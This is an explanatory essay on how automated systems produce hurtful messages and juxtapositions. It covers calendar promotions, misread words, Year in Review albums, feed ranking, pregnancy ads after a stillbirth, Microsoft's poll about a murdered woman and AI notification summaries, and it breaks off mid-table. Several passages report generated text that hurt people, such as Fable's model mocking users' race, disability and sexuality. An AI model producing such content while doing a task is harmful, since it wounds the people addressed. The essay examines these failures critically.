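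KFC told Snopes that it used "a semi-automated content creation process linked to calendars that include national observances". The process combined a cheese promotion with the day's calendar entry, which was a day of mourning. Observances include both carnivals and commemorations of murder, so each entry needed a label to distinguish them. One employee could have labelled a year's entries in an afternoon. A list of permitted days would have been safer still, because the process would not have produced a message for any day the employee forgot.

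KFC had planned for a person to check the message, as Taylor (2022) noted in *KFC blames bot for chicken promotion*, but it went out without approval. About an hour later, KFC sent a second notification that blamed "an error in our system". In a later statement, which Semafor's *KFC Germany apologizes following crispy chicken promotion tied to Kristallnacht memorial* (2022) also reported, KFC said instead that staff had not properly followed the internal review process. Nothing in that statement suggests that the software that wrote the message malfunctioned. The software found an observance and attached an offer to it, as it was designed to do.

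### One word with two meanings

A magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck the Indonesian island of Lombok on 5 August 2018. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported a few days later that it had killed at least 347 people. Many Indonesian speakers wrote on Facebook that they hoped people would survive, using the word "selamat", which means "safe" or "unhurt" but also "congratulations". Facebook highlighted the word and sent balloons and confetti across the screen.

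A Facebook spokeswoman explained in Vice's *Facebook added balloons and confetti to posts about the earthquake in Indonesia* that typing "congrats" triggered the animation and that the feature was available worldwide. The animation was a template that played whenever the letters of a congratulatory word appeared. Someone had presumably entered the Indonesian equivalent of "congrats" without considering what else the word could mean. Herman Saksono, an Indonesian doctoral student of human-computer interaction who drew attention to the animations, told Vice he would have expected Facebook to test such a feature against the languages and cultures of the people who would use it.

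Facebook could have found the second meaning of "selamat" in a dictionary, but knowing it would not have fixed the rule. Taking the word off the list would also have stopped the balloons for real congratulations. To keep those balloons, the software would have had to interpret every sentence containing the word, and there is no limit to how many such sentences people can write. Facebook turned the feature off locally.

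People on Lombok were using Safety Check, Facebook's feature for telling friends and relatives that they were safe after a disaster, so Facebook's software already had a record of the earthquake while it was adding balloons to posts about it. Facebook could also have suspended celebratory animations wherever Safety Check was active. This cruder check would have required no knowledge of Indonesian, but it would have missed posts by Indonesians living elsewhere.

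Balloons may be the wrong tone even when "selamat" is correctly read to mean that someone has survived, though a designer might think they suit good news. Siane Monreal, a social media manager at the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked people to imagine waiting for hours, fearing the worst, and then learning on Facebook that their loved ones were alive, with balloons. "That's not a celebration, and it's not appropriate," she said, according to the Jakarta Post. Facebook also added the balloons to users' own words, so a worried friend could appear to have chosen them.

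### The most-liked photograph of the year

In December 2014, Facebook was promoting Year in Review, a feature that assembled a user's posts into an album to share. The default caption was "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part of it." The web consultant Eric Meyer had avoided making an album because his daughter Rebecca had died of brain cancer that year, aged six. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer wrote that Facebook put an advertisement for the feature in his feed on Christmas Eve. It showed Rebecca's face surrounded by party artwork under the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!"

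Facebook did not publish the rule that chose the photograph. Shalby (2014), in *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'*, wrote that the feature used a person's most popular posts, measured by engagement regardless of the circumstances. BetaNews' *Facebook apologizes for miserable, automated Year In Review posts* also assumed that interaction counted, and pointed out that news of a death brings many responses. Meyer wrote that it is hard for a programmer to tell whether a picture has many likes "because it's hilarious, astounding, or heartbreaking".

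Such a rule can strongly favour grief. Suppose a user with 300 friends posts three photographs in a year. Facebook at that time had only a Like button, so friends used it to express sympathy as well as pleasure.

| Photograph | Likes given in pleasure | Likes given in sympathy | Total available to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day at the beach | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A new puppy | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| A portrait posted with news of a child's death | 0 | 180 | 180 |

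The rule picks the portrait because few people who know the family will ignore news of a death, while friends may scroll past a beach photo. For this user, the rule does worse than choosing at random, which would pick the portrait only one time in three.

Testing might not reveal the problem. Suppose 2% of users have posted about a death that year, and the rule finds a happy picture for everyone else. The team that built it will see a success rate of about 98%, but the rule will fail for nearly everyone who posted about a death, or about 20,000 people in a million users. Meyer likewise wrote that the code "works in the overwhelming majority of cases".

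Meyer proposed two changes. The first was to show no photograph until the user had asked to see pictures from the year. The second was to offer a preview with a simple yes or no, ask anyone who declined whether Facebook should ask again later or never, and respect the answer. Facebook had a menu option for hiding the advertisement, but Meyer thought that few people knew about it, and the advertisement kept coming back with new festive backgrounds. He accepted that software might never reliably detect who wanted to look back on their year, but asking them was easy.

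Readers' comments under the post support asking users rather than trying to detect painful pictures automatically. One reader proposed a filter that would skip a picture if at least 10% of the comments on it contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences". That would probably have caught the portrait in the example. It would not have helped another reader, whose review showed the reader and their wife of less than a year with a man the couple had met on holiday. She had since left the reader for him, but friends had presumably written nothing sad under the picture. A third reader, whose father had died, was hurt to find that the review began and ended with pictures of him, but chose to post it anyway to share what the year had really been like, a choice that a filter would have taken away.

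The post drew worldwide coverage, and many people blamed young, privileged programmers who had never known pain. In *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, Meyer (2014) rejected this explanation and apologised to the Year in Review team for the attention. His counterexample was ThinkUp, a service that produced reports on people's social media use. It had described the link to Rebecca's obituary, in upbeat wording, as his "most popular shared link". Meyer knew ThinkUp's makers, Gina Trapani and Anil Dash, and counted them among the smartest and most caring people he had met. He concluded that both teams had designed for happy cases and failed to anticipate unhappy ones.

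Facebook invited Meyer to talk to its design and content teams in the spring of 2015. That year's Year in Review was more restrained, and Meyer (2015), in *A “Year in Review” Review*, called it "a significant step forward". A more restrained template suits more posts, since a line about memories can accompany either a holiday or a funeral, but it still doesn't check what the posts contain. In 2019, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News described a celebratory video that Facebook had automatically made from a year of posts by a user calling himself "Abdel-Rahim Moussa, the Caliphate", which ended with Facebook thanking him for being there.

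### A euphemism spelled out

At the BAFTA film awards in London on 22 February 2026, John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette's syndrome, involuntarily shouted a racial slur while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were on stage. Google later sent some phones an alert linking to a Hollywood Reporter article about the incident. TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for ‘Sinners’ News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026) reported that the alert invited readers to "See more on" the slur, which it spelled out in full.

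This template was promotional rather than cheerful, presenting the inserted text as a topic that readers might want to explore. Journalists had used a euphemism in their news reports to avoid an offensive word. According to Google's statement in The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word*, the system had "recognised a euphemism for an offensive term on several web pages" and had then put the term itself into the notification.

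Google has not described the rule in more detail. Connecting different terms for the same subject is usually useful, since someone who follows news about "the Big Apple" probably wants stories that say "New York". A euphemism is an exception, because people choose it to avoid saying the other word.

The distinction between using a word and mentioning it helps to explain the offence. In an example from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), the sentence "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while a remark that "Bananas" has seven letters only mentions it. The news articles mentioned the slur indirectly, but when it appeared after "See more on", it was used as the name of a subject.

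The paper on use and mention mainly addresses the opposite error, in which software blocks people who quote hateful language to oppose it. A simple list of banned words would cause that error in many articles and comments, but it would do little damage in short news alerts, which hardly ever need to spell out a slur. The alert therefore needed only a very simple check, and Google had one. Google said that its safety filters "did not properly trigger", without saying why. They may have examined the text before the substitution, when it contained only the euphemism.

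Google also said that its notifications are meant to "accurately characterise content from across the web", according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage*. This one was accurate in a narrow sense, since the articles were about that word, but it was still not fit to appear on a phone's screen.

Early reports blamed AI for a racial slur in a Google push alert. Engadget's *Google sent an AI-generated push alert that included a racial slur* relied on Deadline, the trade publication that first made this claim. Google then said that the error "did not involve AI", and Deadline added a clarification. But in November 2026, the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, still described the alert as AI-generated in its entry *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology*.

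The monitor's use of AI may explain why. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news reports into incidents and other events. When the monitor adds an incident, a model writes its summary from three articles. A summary written from the first reports would repeat their label, and a later correction would not automatically change the summary.

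People could also disagree about what counts as AI. The OECD defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or recommendations, so software that recognises euphemisms on web pages might qualify. Google presumably meant that no generative model had written the alert, but nobody outside the company can check this.

### What a language model would fix

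None of the three companies blamed a language model for any of the four failures. KFC's message went out three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Facebook's two failures were years older. A calendar, a word match, a count of reactions and a substitution were enough to cause them. Such incidents are therefore not by themselves evidence of how well AI models judge tone. Readers can rarely tell from a message what produced it. When Substack's app promoted a Nazi newsletter in a push alert, the company called it an error, according to Engadget's *Substack accidentally sent push alerts promoting a Nazi publication*, but that could mean a fault in a template, a fault in a recommender or an employee's mistake.

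The incidents also don't show that a model would have done better. That depends on whether the missing information was in the text.

| Case | What the rule used | What it needed to know | Could a language model tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFC | The date and name of an observance | That the day is one of mourning | Yes, from the name |
| Lombok | The word "selamat" | Which meaning the writer intended | Usually, from the sentence |
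| Year in Review | Probably the number of reactions | What the picture means to this person now | Sometimes, from captions and comments |
| BAFTA alert | A euphemism and the term it stands for | That the term should not appear | Yes, but so could a word list |

There is good evidence for the Lombok case, though it comes from English. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave models sentences and asked them to pick the intended sense of a word from a dictionary's list. The best model was right 95.6% of the time. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, tested broader distinctions between senses, which are closer to the difference between "safe" and "congratulations". A large open model from the 2024 Llama 3 family scored 97.0%.

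Both tests supplied the possible senses. Zhou and colleagues also asked the Llama model whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It was right 95.3% of the time with the senses listed and 85.9% without them. A designer should therefore give the model both meanings of "selamat", but someone must first find out that it has two.

Software that misread the word's sense 5% of the time would still put balloons on 5,000 of every 100,000 messages about an earthquake. The real error rate might well be lower, since the senses are easy to tell apart. But balloons can be inappropriate even when the software identifies the congratulatory sense correctly, as when someone sarcastically congratulates the government on a slow rescue effort.

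In the KFC case, a model could easily recognise the anniversary and still produce something offensive. If it is instructed to write a promotion for every observance, it may write a more tactful one that mentions the victims respectfully before advertising chicken. KFC should have sent nothing, and a system can do that only if its designers have allowed for it. In Year in Review, a model could have detected the condolences under Rebecca's picture, but not a separation that nobody had mentioned on Facebook, so there would still be a case for asking users first.

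A generative model can also introduce its own faults. In late 2024, the book app Fable used an OpenAI model to write each user a playful summary of their year's reading. Wired's *A Book App Used AI to ‘Roast’ Its Users* (2025) reported that one reader's summary ended "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?" Another summary called the writer Danny Groves a "diversity devotee" and asked whether he was ever in the mood for a straight white man's perspective. Other users said their summaries made inappropriate comments about disability and sexual orientation. Fable first removed the instruction to tease the reader and planned an opt-out, then withdrew the summaries.

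The model had replaced the fixed wording, but someone at Fable had still chosen one tone for every reader in advance. Current models may well handle that instruction more tactfully, but their output is harder to check than a fixed template. An editor can read all of a template's fixed wording before anyone else sees it. Fable's summaries were different for each user, so the company would have had to pay someone to read them all or have an editor check only a sample.

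## Recommendations that ignore what has happened to a person

A recommender is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, as in the main feeds of Instagram, TikTok and X. Unlike templates, recommenders usually add no words of their own, so their failures of tone come from showing an item to the wrong person, at the wrong time or next to the wrong thing. A friend's picture of a newborn baby is welcome to nearly everyone who knows the parents, but not to someone whose own baby has just died.

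### How a feed chooses what comes first

In notes to its published code, X (2026) describes how its For You feed works. The software gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the person follows and ones from elsewhere that suit the person's past behaviour. It removes duplicates, posts the person has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A model then predicts how likely the person is to do things such as like each remaining post, reply to it, linger on it or mute its author. The software combines these predictions into a score for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes much the same process at LinkedIn.

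The score of an item *i* is a weighted sum:

score(*i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*i*) + …

Each *p* is a predicted reaction, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of a later version of X's code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and each second of viewing 0.004. The table applies these weights to invented predictions for someone whose partner left last week.

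| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected seconds of viewing | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The former partner's photograph with someone new | 2% | 1% | 45 | 0.240 | 0.060 |
| A friend's cooking video | 15% | 1% | 12 | 0.173 | 0.125 |
| A comedian's joke | 20% | 0.2% | 6 | 0.134 | 0.110 |

The system puts the photograph first only because it predicts that the person will stare at it for 45 seconds. That prediction may be accurate, but the ranking score doesn't account for why the person is staring, so a more accurate model would put the photograph first more reliably.

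Some platforms treat viewing time as a sign of pleasure. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists "how likely you are to enjoy this post" among its predictions, and time spent on a post among the signals behind that prediction. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Instagram also gives extra credit to some posts predicted to hold a viewer for longer than a baseline average. A painful post could easily earn that credit.

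X's score includes negative weights for predicted reactions such as blocking an author or reporting a post. These help only if the model predicts such a reaction, and few people would report an ordinary photograph. The Knight First Amendment Institute praised an earlier version of Twitter's code for apparently not counting time spent lingering on a post, because counting it promotes material that people "can't help rubbernecking".

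Platforms could change the weights they give to reactions without having to improve their predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, separates predicting people's reactions from deciding how much each reaction should count, which it calls "a judgment made by the platform". But giving less weight to viewing time would also push down long articles that people read with care and never like or share. Instagram sets its weights through live experiments that aim to improve a few chosen measures. Chen and colleagues report that their changes increased visits and daily users across Meta's apps, but both measures also count people who are miserable and keep coming back.

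### A joke after a report of deaths

Even when each item in a feed suits the person, the order can be wrong. X's model scores each candidate post without any information about the others, so the software can store the scores and reuse them, for up to three minutes according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. But if a report of deaths scores 0.30 and a joke scores 0.29, the joke may come straight after the report. This is a juxtaposition failure, and scoring either post more accurately would not prevent it.

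*Digital drowning* (2026), a commentary in The Star, criticizes feeds in which "A war is followed by a meme; grief is followed by a giveaway." Newspapers have always carried both news and entertainment, as the commentary acknowledges, but an editor can put them on different pages.

Feeds do have later steps that compare items. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that reorders posts because the top-ranked ones all come from the same person. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and favours a varied selection, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. This variety probably makes clashes more common, since a sombre post is less likely to appear among other sombre posts.

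*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's software also sorts posts by whether they are safe for brands, and may rearrange them so that advertisements appear only beside compatible posts. Neither description of the code mentions a similar check for ordinary posts, such as a joke that appears below an obituary.

Whole-page ranking, which scores a complete page instead of separate items, could in principle do this. *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization* (Qiu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Meta, in which a model fills a page from the top. During training, the software tries several candidates for each position, has the model complete the page after each one, and scores the results. If the model tends to put B after A, but a page that begins A, C scores higher than one that begins A, B, training makes the model more likely to choose C.

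The researchers tested this in a simulation where a post's chance of a click depended partly on the posts before it. Arranging posts by their individual merits achieved 75.9% of the best possible page score, compared with 97.2% for the new method. They estimated from the records of a large real feed that the method would improve the page score by 13.9%, but they did not test it on live users.

However, these tests scored pages on the usual reactions. For one set of videos, the score was the sum of predicted clicks, long views and likes, with likes counting ten times as much as the others. For the real feed, it combined predicted engagement with the predicted results of advertisements. A joke after a report of deaths would lower such a score only if it made people less likely to react.

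The method would work with a different page score. A designer could use

new score = engagement score − λ × (number of clashing neighbours),

where λ is the amount of engagement the platform will give up to avoid one clash. The model would then learn to put something neutral between the report and the joke, unless the clash gained more than λ. Somebody would still have to decide which neighbours clash and how large λ should be.

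None of the feed-ranking systems described here has a term for emotional fit. Music services come closer. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) includes Deezer's Flow Moods, which builds playlists around whichever of six moods the listener selects. Matching songs to a stated mood is easier than judging whether two unrelated posts belong together.

Some evidence suggests that a platform could consider feelings without losing users. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports experiments that changed how much hostile political content people saw. Those who saw less reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points respectively, and those who saw more reported increases of similar size. The effects did not last beyond the experiment, and neither change measurably affected how often people used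 the platform each day. The experiments did not test how neighbouring posts affect each other.

### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram* (Kindelan, 2018) reports that advertisements for baby products appeared the first time she picked up her phone after the delivery. In December, she published an open letter to technology companies, listing what they could have known. The table draws on extracts from the letter in The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018) and Aleteia (2018).

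| What happened | Who could see it | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Brockell used the hashtags #30weekspregnant and #babybump | Instagram | Pregnancy |
| She clicked on advertisements for maternity wear | Facebook | Pregnancy |
| She thanked friends for coming to her baby shower | Social networks | Pregnancy |
| She searched for "baby not moving" | Google | Possible trouble |
| She posted nothing for three days, which was unusual for her | Social networks | Possible trouble |
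| She announced the death, using the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn" | Social networks | Loss |
| Friends replied with 200 teardrop emoticons | Social networks | Loss |

No one company necessarily had all of this information, but any network that carried the announcement had enough. The letter doesn't specify which signals the software used, but the advertisements fit a system that acted on the signs of pregnancy and ignored everything after them. The Daily Dot quoted her as saying that the algorithm "decides you've given birth, assumes a happy result", and then sends advertisements for nursing bras.

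This is probably because advertisers pay to reach pregnant women and new parents. Companies therefore have good reason to build software that detects a pregnancy and predicts what the family will buy next, but nobody pays them to detect when the prediction has failed.

Brockell tried to correct the software by marking advertisements as not relevant, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*. The day after the letter appeared, she saw an advertisement about adoption, though she had not searched for it. This may have been a coincidence, or the software may have detected her loss and used it to target her with a different kind of advertisement.

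Facebook had a more direct control deep in its advertising settings. The Mighty explained that users could hide three topics: alcohol, pets and parenting. A bereaved mother had to know that the setting existed, find it, and choose "parenting" from the list. Hiding the topic would not have stopped messages from other companies, such as the emails Brockell received about tracking her dead child's credit. The pregnancy charity Tommy's later published a guide, *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*.

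*Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (2021) argues that the problem is general. It says that one in four pregnancies ends in loss, and that targeting software can identify a pregnancy from early searches but doesn't adapt when the person searches for symptoms of loss or joins a support group. It also notes a lack of research on how to design such software differently. Neither the paper nor Brockell's experience establishes how often the advertisements continue after a loss, or for how long.

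### Reminders of a former partner

A breakup is harder for software to recognise than a stillbirth, because the former partners may want to keep some of their connections. *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (Pinter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 American adults, aged 19 to 46, who had unexpectedly come across upsetting material about a former partner on Facebook. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and all but one were by phone. The researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts. The study can explain how these encounters happen but not how common they are, because it recruited only people who had had a bad experience.

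Six participants described encounters in the main feed, typically with news of a former partner's new relationship. One had not opened Facebook for two days and still found the announcement at the top. Ten described On This Day, a feature that brought back old posts. Like Year in Review, it could make a happy memory painful. It showed one man a message in which his former wife had called him the best husband ever.

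Eleven participants came across reminders of former partners in shared spaces, such as a mutual friend's comments or an event page. One woman had blocked her former husband and their mutual friends, but Facebook still suggested relatives of his new girlfriend's wife as friends. In The Conversation, Pinter mentioned someone who was upset by a holiday photograph that didn't show their former partner, because the couple had taken the trip together.

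Pinter and colleagues call the relatives, friends, groups and events surrounding a couple the "social periphery". Facebook's tools for breakups dealt mainly with the link between the two people and left the periphery in place. Software often estimates closeness from mutual friends and frequent contact, and by those measures two people who lived together for ten years may still look close after a breakup.

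Only four of the 19 participants had used the unfriend or block features, and seven were still Facebook friends with the former partner. One participant thought that unfriending would rule out a later friendship. Another, who learned during the interview that he could block someone from On This Day, wondered what else he would lose if he hid 13 years of his life. When one woman removed her name from family photographs, her relatives took offence.

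The researchers suggested that Facebook explain how each setting affects photographs, posts and what the other person can see. For events, they proposed putting practical details first and showing the guest list only to people who ask for it. But hiding an event altogether might lead to a worse surprise in person. They also advised designers to list the kinds of connection that can lead to upsetting encounters, and warned against simply blocking everyone connected to a former partner.

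### Whether software should infer a loss

One of Pinter's participants asked why an algorithm that could choose an advertisement from a single Google search could not notice that he had not interacted with his former girlfriend online in almost two years. Brockell similarly argues in her letter that companies should infer such changes. If a company has already worked out that a woman is pregnant, choosing not to detect her loss does little to protect her privacy and leaves the company acting on a false belief about her.

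But detecting a loss would require more sensitive data. The software would have to examine support group memberships, searches about symptoms and perhaps private messages. The company might then hold a record of a miscarriage that the woman had not mentioned to her family. Such information can spread, and Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, cite an investigation which found that Meta Pixel, a tracking tool on websites, had passed on sensitive medical information.

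The software would also make many mistakes, because recent losses are rare among users. Suppose that 5,000 people in a million have recently lost a pregnancy, and that a detector classifies 95% of people correctly whether or not they have had a loss. It would find 4,750 of them and wrongly flag 49,750 other people, so only about 9% of the people it flagged would have had a loss.

How much these errors matter depends on what the software does next. If it wrongly guesses that a woman has lost her pregnancy and stops showing her baby advertisements, she misses some offers for prams, but a message of condolence would frighten her. Any automatic response should therefore be silent and easy to reverse, and should not reveal the guess to anyone else.

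Even a correct inference can hurt people if the software uses it to increase engagement. *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken* (Wolfe, New York Times, 2026) describes an accountant whose TikTok feed filled with breakup videos within days of a breakup. She welcomed them at first, but when she wanted to move on after several weeks, they kept reappearing despite her attempts to block them. TikTok could do this just by following what she watched, without a label saying "heartbroken".

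TikTok said in 2021 that it was testing ways to limit videos that may be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". Hiding every breakup video would be a mistake, though. Another woman told Wolfe that such videos had helped her understand what was wrong with her relationship and cope with losing it.

### Letting people say what they want

A setting that reduces baby advertisements avoids much of the privacy problem. Users need not give a reason for turning it on, and their choice reveals little, because people who have never wanted children can use it too. Users can also decide when to turn it off.

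Facebook lets people choose to "See less" of an advertising topic, but Castleman and Korolova found little evidence that this setting worked in early 2024. They recruited 201 people and studied two topics, parenting and weight control. They told a randomly chosen half of each group to select "See less" for their topic, then compared the advertisements people saw before and up to about a week afterwards. Among those who used the setting for parenting, the share of related advertisements fell from 16.3% to 13.9%, while it rose from 13.0% to 19.1% in the comparison group. Neither this difference nor the one for weight control was statistically significant.

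The control seemed to work worst for women aged 25 to 45, the group the researchers considered most likely to be new parents. Among women in this group who used it, the share of parenting advertisements rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while among other users it fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. After correction for multiple tests, this result passed only the study's lenient threshold (*p* = 0.085, against a limit of 0.1).

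Castleman and Korolova suspect that the control was designed for an older system. The control stopped advertisers from selecting people by their interest in a topic, but Meta's newer software can find an audience without the advertiser naming any interest. An advertiser could therefore comply with the control while the software continued to find the same people.

The study was small, with at most 22 advertisements per person, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants in the parenting group also had young children at home, and the researchers asked those who had seen no parenting advertisements to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers. The study therefore tested whether the control could override continuing signs of interest. A bereaved parent may leave similar signs by cancelling orders or returning a pram.

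People can also describe their wishes in more detail. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven design workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants struggled to connect what they did on a platform with what it showed them next and how they felt afterwards. They designed feeds that let people explain the context of their reactions and say directly what they wanted to see.

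*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes software that interviews people about their preferences and turns the answers into a short description for ranking posts. Its instructions tell the language model not to extrapolate from what the person said, and they allow people to decline to answer. Someone could ask such a system for fewer posts about babies and more about gardening without mentioning a death. The request would not affect advertisements unless the platform applied it to them too.

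## AI-written polls, articles and summaries in the news

Recommenders show people items written by others, but news platforms and phones also produce text of their own. They add features such as polls to a publisher's article, write or rewrite whole articles, and shorten articles and messages to a few words. An added feature can clash with an article that was fine without it. A rewritten article can distort the original, and a shortened message can keep the facts but lose the sender's kindness.

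### A poll on how a woman died

In October 2023, Microsoft Start ran a poll beside a Guardian article about the death of Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo instructor, at a school in Sydney. The poll asked "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" and offered murder, accident or suicide as answers. O'Sullivan and Gordon write in *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news after replacing staff* that James's murder caused widespread grief in Australia and started a national conversation about violence against women.

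One reader called it the most "pathetic, disgusting poll" they had ever seen. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that some readers who blamed the newspaper wanted the writer fired. Some of the comments were already five days old when The Verge wrote about the poll, in an article that AIPressRoom reposted, so readers had probably been complaining for days before Microsoft took the poll down.

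Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. She warned of distress to James's family and of damage to the reporters who wrote the story and to the paper's reputation for "trusted, sensitive journalism". According to Axios, Bateson asked Microsoft to add a note taking full responsibility for the poll and to promise not to use experimental technology on or beside Guardian journalism without the newspaper's approval. Microsoft said it had "deactivated Microsoft-generated polls for all news articles" and was investigating the cause.

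Microsoft's statement did not explain how the poll came about, but the task itself may explain it. A program that writes a poll for an article needs a question that the article leaves open and that readers can answer without special knowledge. For a preview of a cup final, that question is who will win, and for a plan to close a street to cars, it is whether the council should go ahead. In a report of an unexplained death, the main open question is how the person died, so a program that must produce a poll will tend to use that one.

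The poll's three answers were sensible and close to the categories a coroner chooses from, but readers had neither a coroner's evidence nor a coroner's duty to decide. The poll could only collect guesses, and its results would have shown how many strangers thought that a murdered woman had killed herself.

James's death had led Australians to discuss violence against women, so the generator could have asked a less cruel question about prevention. But a row of buttons is a poor way to discuss a killing from the week before, and asking nothing would have been better. The generator, like KFC's software, may not have had that option. Microsoft's remedy also removed harmless polls, but it did not depend on software judging each story correctly.

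### An obituary and a food bank

Two articles on Microsoft's news portal, MSN, had already drawn similar criticism that summer and autumn. In September, MSN carried a report on the unexpected death of Brandon Hunter, a former basketball player for the Boston Celtics and Orlando Magic, under the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". In *Microsoft Publishes Garbled AI Article Calling Tragically Deceased NBA Player "Useless"*, Tangermann traced the report to an outside publisher called Race Track, whose only byline was an anonymous "Editor". The report had the same structure as a TMZ Sports story, with many of the words changed.

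In Race Track's articles, the new word is usually a synonym for the wrong sense of the old one, so these changes probably arose from synonym substitution.

| Likely original | Race Track's version | Sense in which the words match |
|---|---|---|
| dead at 42 | useless at 42 | A dead battery is useless |
| passed away | handed away | To pass the salt is to hand it over |
| a forward (a playing position) | a ahead | To move forward is to move ahead |
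| Medical Center | Medical Heart | The centre of a city is its heart |
| Hall of Fame | Corridor of Fame | A hall can be a corridor |

The original headline in the first row is a guess, because Tangermann does not give one, but "dead at 42" is a common form for such news. The second row suggests that the text was rewritten more than once. TMZ's opening sentence used "has died", which nobody would turn directly into "handed away", so somebody or something had probably paraphrased the story before the word-swapping software processed it.

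The same fault produced all of these errors, and most are merely silly. Few people who knew Hunter would be hurt to read that he had "performed in 67 video games". "Useless" is worse because the headline happens to make sense as an insult to a man who had just died.

Microsoft removed the article and said it was improving its systems for catching inaccurate information from its partners. MSN kept publishing new articles by Race Track at first, but everything on the publisher's page later disappeared. It is unclear what software Race Track used. Tangermann called the article "seemingly AI-generated", but a simple thesaurus program could have made the same substitutions. It is also unclear whether anyone at Race Track or Microsoft read the article before it appeared. Microsoft, which had replaced news editors with automation in 2020, would not tell O'Sullivan and Gordon how many human editors,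 if any, still worked on the site.

In August 2023, Microsoft published a list of 15 things to do in Ottawa under the byline "Microsoft Travel", with the Ottawa Food Bank in third place. CTV News' *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa* quoted a line from the charity's website: "Life is challenging enough. Imagine facing it on an empty stomach." In the travel list, this became "Life is already difficult enough. Consider going into it on an empty stomach."

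Word by word, the new version is a fair paraphrase. "Consider" can mean "imagine", and "going into it" can mean "facing it", with "it" still referring to life. In a travel guide, however, "consider" usually introduces a suggestion and "going into it" sounds like visiting a place, so an appeal for sympathy with hungry people became advice to tourists. Windows Central's *Microsoft blames human error, not AI* reflects the same reading, replacing "it" with "[the food bank]" in its quotation of the line. Rachael Wilson, the food bank's chief executive, called the wording "incredibly insensitive and insulting" to the people who rely on the city's food programmes, but hoped the blunder might at least bring them some support.

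Microsoft first said that it was investigating how the article had got through its review process. It later blamed human error and said that the text came from "a combination of algorithmic techniques with human review", not from a large language model or any other AI system. The statement did not identify the techniques or the human error. Any reviewer can hardly have read the article carefully, since its introduction listed the food bank among "beautiful attractions that you just cannot miss", and CTV News found several wrong pictures, including one of an arena in Dallas for a hockey game in Ottawa.

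Neither article is therefore good evidence of how language models write about death or poverty. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but publishers still have accidents with them. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of these accidents for the trade publication Press Gazette, though it cannot show how rare they are among all the articles that AI helps to write.

Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes an experiment in which the Daily Beast, an American tabloid, used AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. The software could write jokes, but a factual error got past the safeguards. A publisher that checks only how well AI imitates its style may therefore miss factual errors, and fact-checking alone would not have stopped Microsoft's poll.

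### A break-up in ten words

In October 2024, Apple released notification summaries for iPhones, which shorten messages, emails and alerts from other apps. Developers had already found some of Apple's instructions to its language model in a test version of its Mac software. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* quotes the instruction for messages, which tells the model to prefer "clauses instead of complete sentences" and to stay within ten words. Apple also told the model to focus on key details such as names, places and dates. The quoted instruction does not mention tone.

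On his birthday, shortly before the release, a software developer in New York who was testing the feature learned from a summary that his girlfriend had left him. It read, "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment." Disotto, in *No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment*, complained that such summaries "lack human empathy", while TechSpot pointed out that this one was accurate. It also followed Apple's instructions exactly, with two clauses and ten words.

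Neither article gives the girlfriend's original message, but an invented one shows what a summary of this kind leaves out.

| Part of the message | What it does | What remains in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to do this today. | Apologises, and acknowledges the bad timing | Nothing |
| I think we should stop seeing each other. | Breaks the news, softened by "I think" | Ending relationship |
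| You've been very good to me. | Thanks and consoles | Nothing |
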